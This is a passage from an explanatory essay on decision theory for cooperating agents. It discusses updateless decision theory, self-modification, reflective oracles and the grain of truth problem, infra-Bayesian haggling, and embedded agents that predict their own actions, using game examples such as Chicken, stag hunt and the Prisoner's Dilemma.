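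How one divides the prior matters even more for the digit of π. If "odd" and "even" are separate hypotheses, handing over control loses 10¹⁰ paperclips under the odd hypothesis and gains none there, so Clippy keeps control under Geometric UDT. If both results belong to one hypothesis, Geometric UDT maximises the average over them, as UDT does, and Clippy should hand over control if it expects Staply to do the same. Weighting the hypotheses by their probabilities doesn't change this. Dai's question about how far back to go becomes one about which facts separate one hypothesis from another.

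### Whether an agent would keep its own rule

The usual objection to changing the prior is that an agent would rewrite itself beforehand to prevent the change. It assumes that a plain UDT agent would not rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a proof of this, and they sketch some proofs.

For UDT 1.1, the paper assumes that payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that behaves the same way without it and has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper treats this result as unsatisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses everything in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

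A UDT 1.0 agent decides separately each time, so it does have to trust its later choices. It also has a reason not to, because it can fail to coordinate with itself, as with the $10 and $20 prizes. The paper's first result for UDT 1.0 rules out such failures by assumption. Another result requires less direct assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation.
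- Forcing a response by self-modification is worth the same as being an agent that would have responded in that way anyway.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, but not which actions it will take.
- The best response to one observation stays the same when the agent also takes into account its best response to another.
- The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as the value of the best available choice.

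Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper calls the last assumption rather strong and compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

The assumptions are harder to meet when other agents are involved. CliqueBot violates the first requirement, that only behaviour matters, because it defects against any program with different text, even one that behaves identically. A UDT agent facing CliqueBot would have a reason to rewrite itself as an exact copy. A commenter on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* raised a similar doubt about the value of forcing a response. A person who programs an AI to act in a certain way makes a choice that correlates mainly with other people's choices. If the AI decides for itself a thousand years later, its choice correlates mainly with those of other advanced AIs.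 The two decisions can therefore have different consequences even if they lead to the same action. Demski agreed that ruling this out is a big assumption, but thought that any result of this kind would need one like it.

Open-minded agents may have less reason to keep their rule. Macé and colleagues think that such an agent would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness requires more computation, if it might lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent now rejects, or if others respond differently to closed-minded agents. The last reason applies in their game of Chicken, where Alice gets 0 with a closed mind and −1 with an open one against a driver who can predict her. If she expects to meet only such drivers, she would rather commit before any other possibility occurs to her.

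## General reasoners that model each other

The game between Alice and the driver assumes that the driver can predict her and doesn't explain how the driver learned to. Alice doesn't try to predict the driver in return. FairBot reasons about a program that reasons about it, but its programmer had to specify what counts as cooperation. Several researchers have instead looked for agents that learn about each other the same way they learn about everything else, hoping that cooperation would follow from general reasoning.

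### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and gives each a positive probability. If one of them is true, its predictions of what it will observe converge to the truth. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer used this fact to show that Bayesian players in a repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. The result requires each player's prior to contain a *grain of truth*, which means it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do.

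This condition is hard to meet. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might use. Alice's best strategy, given her beliefs, may not be on Bob's list. If we add it, Bob's beliefs change, and his new best strategy may be missing from Alice's list. Adding that one changes Alice's best strategy, and so on. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies of players who consider every strategy in it.

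Even AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, has this problem. Its hypotheses cover every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of them describes a world with a second AIXI in it.

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), giving players ordinary oracles only helps a stronger player predict a weaker one. If Alice and Bob could each use an oracle to predict the other, Bob could ask what Alice expects him to do and then do the opposite.

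### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their players use a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above a given number *q*. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly *q*, in which case it may answer at random.

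The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes with probability ½, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so both answers are allowed.

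With such an oracle, the best strategy for a player who considers every strategy in the class is also in the class. The oracle is *limit-computable*, which means an ordinary program can make a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, though the program can't tell how close its guesses are.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, and they supplied a solution. They proved that Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

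If the players don't know the game, a Bayesian player may never try the action that would correct a false belief, so being Bayesian isn't enough to guarantee convergence. The convergence result for unknown games therefore uses *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again.

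### Why these agents still defect

Chicken shows what the oracle contributes. Going straight is better if the other driver swerves with probability above 1/3. Let each driver ask the oracle whether this is so, and go straight if the answer is yes. Exactly three patterns of answers are consistent:

- The row driver hears yes and the column driver hears no.
- The column driver hears yes and the row driver hears no.
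- Each hears yes with probability 2/3, so each swerves with probability exactly 1/3.

These are the three Nash equilibria of Chicken. The drivers only maximise expected utility. They end up in an equilibrium because the oracle's answers must be correct, and correct answers about players who respond to them as well as possible describe an equilibrium. In the third case, the randomness comes from the oracle, since the drivers never toss a coin.

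In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect. The oracle's answer about what the other player does doesn't change with the asker's own choice (*r* equals *s* in the earlier notation), so defecting is better whatever the answer is. Repeating the game makes cooperation possible, but the convergence theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach.

The oracle has to make that selection. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post on a rival approach, objects that reflective oracles involve an arbitrary choice from an enormous space of consistent answers, and that all the agents have to make the same choice. In Chicken, if a driver whose oracle uses the first pattern meets one whose oracle uses the second, both get the answer yes and crash.

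### Cooperative oracles

A *cooperative oracle* is a reflective oracle that selects among the consistent answers by how good they are for the players. In the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Demski suggested combining such an oracle with ordinary expected-utility maximisers. They would still play Nash equilibria, but ones close to Pareto optimal *among the Nash equilibria*. He thought this would extend UDT 1.1's choice of a good joint policy to agents with different utility functions.

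In stag hunt, such an oracle selects the equilibrium in which both hunt stag and get 4 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so the oracle has no better one to select. It doesn't help in Chicken either, because none of the three equilibria is a Pareto improvement on another.

Slepnev had once been excited about reflective oracles, but he lost interest when he realised that the players could do better than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if the oracle had a "will of its own" that pulled them towards Pareto-optimal outcomes. He saw this as another way of imposing a solution on the players. He had made a similar complaint about the research that led to FairBot, predicting that it would produce a "zoo of solutions" and no single best one. Demski thought that game theory might well be such a zoo, though he had recently become more hopeful.

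Slepnev's objection is strong for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Choosing among equilibria can't produce cooperation there, so the oracle would have to give a player a different forecast for each of her own actions. The oracle's designer would then have chosen *r* and *s*, the dependence assumption that was supposed to come from general reasoning. The objection is weaker for stag hunt, where the hunters are willing to do their part and only need to expect the same of each other.

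### Taylor's three steps

Jessica Taylor set out a plan for this kind of work in *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, the 2018 post with the noisy coordination game:

1. Solve common-payoff games for players who reason about each other with something like reflective oracles.
2. Extend the solution to players with different utility functions.
3. Extend it to agents who are part of the world they reason about and are uncertain about logical facts.

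Taylor wrote that step 1 was still unsolved. She wanted a condition that each player could check individually and that would guarantee the best joint policy.

A follow-up post, *Reducing collective rationality to individual optimization in common-payoff games using MCMC*, appeared a month later. MCMC stands for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that search by making random changes. In a standard version, the players revise their choices one at a time and are more likely to pick an option with a higher common payoff *u*. In the long run, each combination of choices occurs with probability proportional to *e*^(*βu*), where *β* measures how strongly the players favour higher payoffs. In Slepnev's matching game, with payoffs of 1 and 2 (in hundreds of dollars) and *β* = 5, both players press the better button about 99.3% of the time in the long run, even if they start at the worse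 one. This happens because an occasional bad choice lets them leave the worse equilibrium.

Individual choices can lead to the best joint policy this way, but the players have to make mistakes on purpose and revise their choices many times. The 2022 theorem by Emmons and colleagues needs no deliberate mistakes, but it guarantees only an equilibrium.

For step 2, the result by Wyeth and colleagues covers players with any utility functions, but it leads only to some approximate Nash equilibrium. The random search doesn't extend easily to players with different utility functions, because they generally have no single *u* to put in the formula. For step 3, research on agents that predict their own actions has removed the boundary between agent and world. Its ideal agents still have unlimited computation, so it doesn't explain how to reason under logical uncertainty.

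### How infra-Bayesian agents haggle

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, avoids the grain of truth problem by allowing incomplete hypotheses. A hypothesis can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open, and the agent judges a policy by the worst case that the hypothesis allows. An agent can therefore learn something true about an opponent who is too complex to model fully.

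*Infra-Bayesian haggling* applies this to repeated games. Each agent knows its own payoffs but not necessarily the other's. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which specifies what the other player might do next, depending on what has happened so far. The value of a hypothesis is the payoff the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Discard every hypothesis that contradicts its experience.
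2. Of those left, keep the ones with the highest value.
3. Pick one of these at random, according to the prior.
4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then return to step 1.

The agent is therefore as optimistic as its experience allows. Every list includes the hypothesis that anything can happen. No observation can contradict this hypothesis, so the agent always has at least one left.

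In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the value of the current hypothesis acts as a demand that falls over time.

| What the agent expects | Its demand | Most the other can get |
|---|---|---|
| The other cooperates while it defects | 5 | 0 |
| The same in every second round, and mutual cooperation otherwise | 4 | 1.5 |
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 3 |
| Anything can happen | 1 | 1, since the agent always defects |

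Both agents start by demanding 5, so both defect and learn they were wrong. If their demands fall at similar speeds, they reach 3 together and can settle on mutual cooperation. If agent 2's demand falls somewhat faster, they may settle on 4 for agent 1 and 1.5 for agent 2. If it falls much faster, agent 2 may reach the last row while agent 1 is still demanding more than 13/3, which would leave agent 2 with less than 1. Agent 2 then defects forever, and agent 1 eventually has to defect too.

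Besides making compatible demands, the agents have to start cooperating at the same time. Their lists therefore include *password hypotheses*, such as "if I play defect, cooperate, defect, the other will then cooperate for as long as I do". Under such a hypothesis, the other player may do anything while the agent plays the password. If one agent finishes its password while the other is still defecting, its hypothesis fails and it tries another. Once both finish in the same round, each sees the other cooperate, and neither ever has a reason to change. For a deal such as 4 and 1.5, they also have to agree on which rounds agent 1 defects in.

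### What is proved about haggling

The post proves that if a hypothesis on the agent's list is true, the agent gets at least that hypothesis's value, minus an error that vanishes as the agent becomes more patient. A second proposition extends this guarantee to any hypothesis of the permitted kind by letting the list grow as the agent becomes more patient. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, so an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is guaranteed at least 1. The proof doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a password hypothesis may not be true of the other agent.

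Two further claims are conjectures, with informal arguments in their favour:

- If a game has a single Pareto-optimal outcome, as stag hunt does, the agents almost certainly reach it, provided they give enough prior weight to passwords of sufficiently varied lengths.
- In any two-player game, the agents end up either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or with one agent playing the strategy that guarantees it the most and the other making the best reply.

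The second possibility in the last conjecture means mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken it means that one driver swerves and the other goes straight, which is Pareto optimal but not very equal.

Even the proved results hold only under restrictive conditions. The hypotheses contain no probabilities, so an agent can't represent an opponent who defects at random 10% of the time, except by expecting that anything can happen. The agent must also be able to undo the effects of its earlier actions, which excludes opponents who play grim trigger. The argument also depends on the optimistic learning rule given above, though the post expresses the hope that a more general condition can replace it.

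With three or more players, the outcome may not be Pareto optimal. In one of the post's examples, each of three players names another, and two who name each other do well at the third player's expense. Suppose, for illustration, that a matching pair gets 5 each and the third player gets 0, while everyone gets 4 if there is no match. Hagglers keep trying for 5 until two of them match, so each expects 10/3 beforehand, which is less than the 4 they would each get if they never matched.

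The agents also have to keep meeting the same opponent. If they faced a new one each round, they could not settle into a pattern. The post says this case needs a new idea, even if the players can see each other's histories.

### Kosoy's reply to Dai

Kosoy had used haggling to answer Wei Dai's doubts about whether UDT was on the right track. She took him to be arguing that UDT had run into open problems, made no progress and reached a dead end. Dai called this slightly stronger than his own wording but basically right. Kosoy replied that her research programme, which studies agents through guarantees about what they learn, had made a lot of progress on the theory of agents since then. She thought this progress supported UDT's intuition and many of its recommendations, but that none of the old formal versions was correct.

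One of Dai's examples was a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player uses CDT. Kosoy admitted that some of her earlier claims about it were wrong. She now expected three identical hagglers to cooperate. If one lowered its demands much more slowly than the others, it might defect while they cooperated. If all three lowered their demands at very different rates, they might all defect.

She also thought that a CDT agent facing a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma would choose to become a haggler, preferably one that lowers its demands slowly. But if both players can choose how fast to lower their demands, the choice resembles Chicken, where lowering them slowly corresponds to going straight. The players are then in a commitment race again, this time over priors and learning speeds. Kosoy expected two identical hagglers to do well here, since both would end up choosing the faster kind.

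Dai found the discussion plausible but was reluctant to change his mind. In his experience, approaches that seem close to solving a philosophical problem usually run into new problems. He also said he would be dissatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy answered that priors are subjective and that no prior is best in every universe.

Her reply is a good reason not to treat UDT's old formulations as the only possible ones, but it doesn't yet solve the problem of different interests. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which she had supervised, Kosoy wrote that the argument was "pretty informal" and that there was not even a rigorous conjecture. She still thought it might be key to understanding how agents interact, partly because haggling between two players typically leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, whereas repeated games have many equilibria that are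 not Pareto optimal.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way for agents to reach cooperation. An *embedded* agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and treats each action it considers as evidence about which universe it is in. If some of those universes contain a copy of the agent, cooperating is evidence that the other player cooperates too. This is EDT reasoning, and the agent's prior determines how strong the evidence is.

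Their main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents who don't know that they are identical. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so later rounds give them no reason to cooperate. Each assigns a prior probability *α* to the other being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a known distribution.

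Against an independent opponent, defecting gains 1 whatever the opponent does. Against a copy, cooperating gains 1, because both get 2 instead of 1. An agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. If *m* is the probability that a policy drawn at random would have produced the actions so far, the probability of a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m}$$

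Suppose *α* is 10%, and half of the remaining policies would have stopped defecting after each of the first few rounds.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | *m* | Probability of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.64 |

The agents defect for four rounds, then cooperate forever, because defecting in the same rounds is evidence that they are copies. But if 20% of policies always defect against a defector, *m* never falls below 0.2, the probability that the agents are copies never exceeds 0.36, and they never cooperate.

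The example depends on the agents having the same prior. Suppose one agent has *α* = 10% and the other has *α* = 30% (this case is not in the paper). The second agent reaches a probability of 0.63 after two rounds and cooperates in the third, while the first still defects. Their different actions prove that they aren't copies, so both defect from then on.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring simple hypotheses justifies a large *α*, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. However, this argument applies most clearly to agents that really are alike. Meulemans and colleagues also construct a universal prior of this kind that contains a grain of truth, using either reflective oracles or a new alternative.

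### What the embedded agents converge to

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. An agent may believe that the other's action depends on its own, as in Spohn's dependency equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in a repeated game converge to approximately such an equilibrium if each agent's prior contains a grain of truth and never rules out any history. If an agent's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about others, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent, so a group of such agents converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

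Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are subjective embedded equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agents' beliefs only have to be right about the actions they actually take. A player who always cooperates never finds out what would have happened if she had defected.

The paper also defines an *embedded equilibrium*, which uses a fixed probability distribution, rather than private beliefs, for what the others would do if an agent took an action that it never takes in equilibrium. An external designer or a natural process supplies this distribution. For example, a researcher might train several agents that must all share the same parameters, so that one can't change without the others. The distribution is a dependence assumption that the definition takes as given. If all the agents start with the same beliefs, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.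 Without this condition, the theorem guarantees only a subjective equilibrium, and some of those don't correspond to any embedded equilibrium.

The guarantee is much weaker if the agents also have to learn what their rewards are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that *any* set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Even cooperating forever with someone who always defects qualifies, if the cooperator believes that defecting would bring disaster. She never defects, so she never learns that she is wrong. Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting methods such as Thompson sampling to make embedded agents explore more.

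The results don't show how agents with different interests should choose a deal. As with dependency equilibria, suitable beliefs can support any deal in the handover game that leaves neither agent worse off than keeping control.

The embedded agents are also not updateless. They choose one action at a time and update on everything they see, so an agent that saw the coin land tails would refuse to pay Omega. Meulemans and colleagues set aside FDT and a version of EDT that evaluates whole policies, because both are hard to formalise in their setting. Haggling may be closer to UDT, since infra-Bayesian agents learn to behave as FDT recommends in most problems that involve predictors, according to *Infra-Bayesian haggling*.
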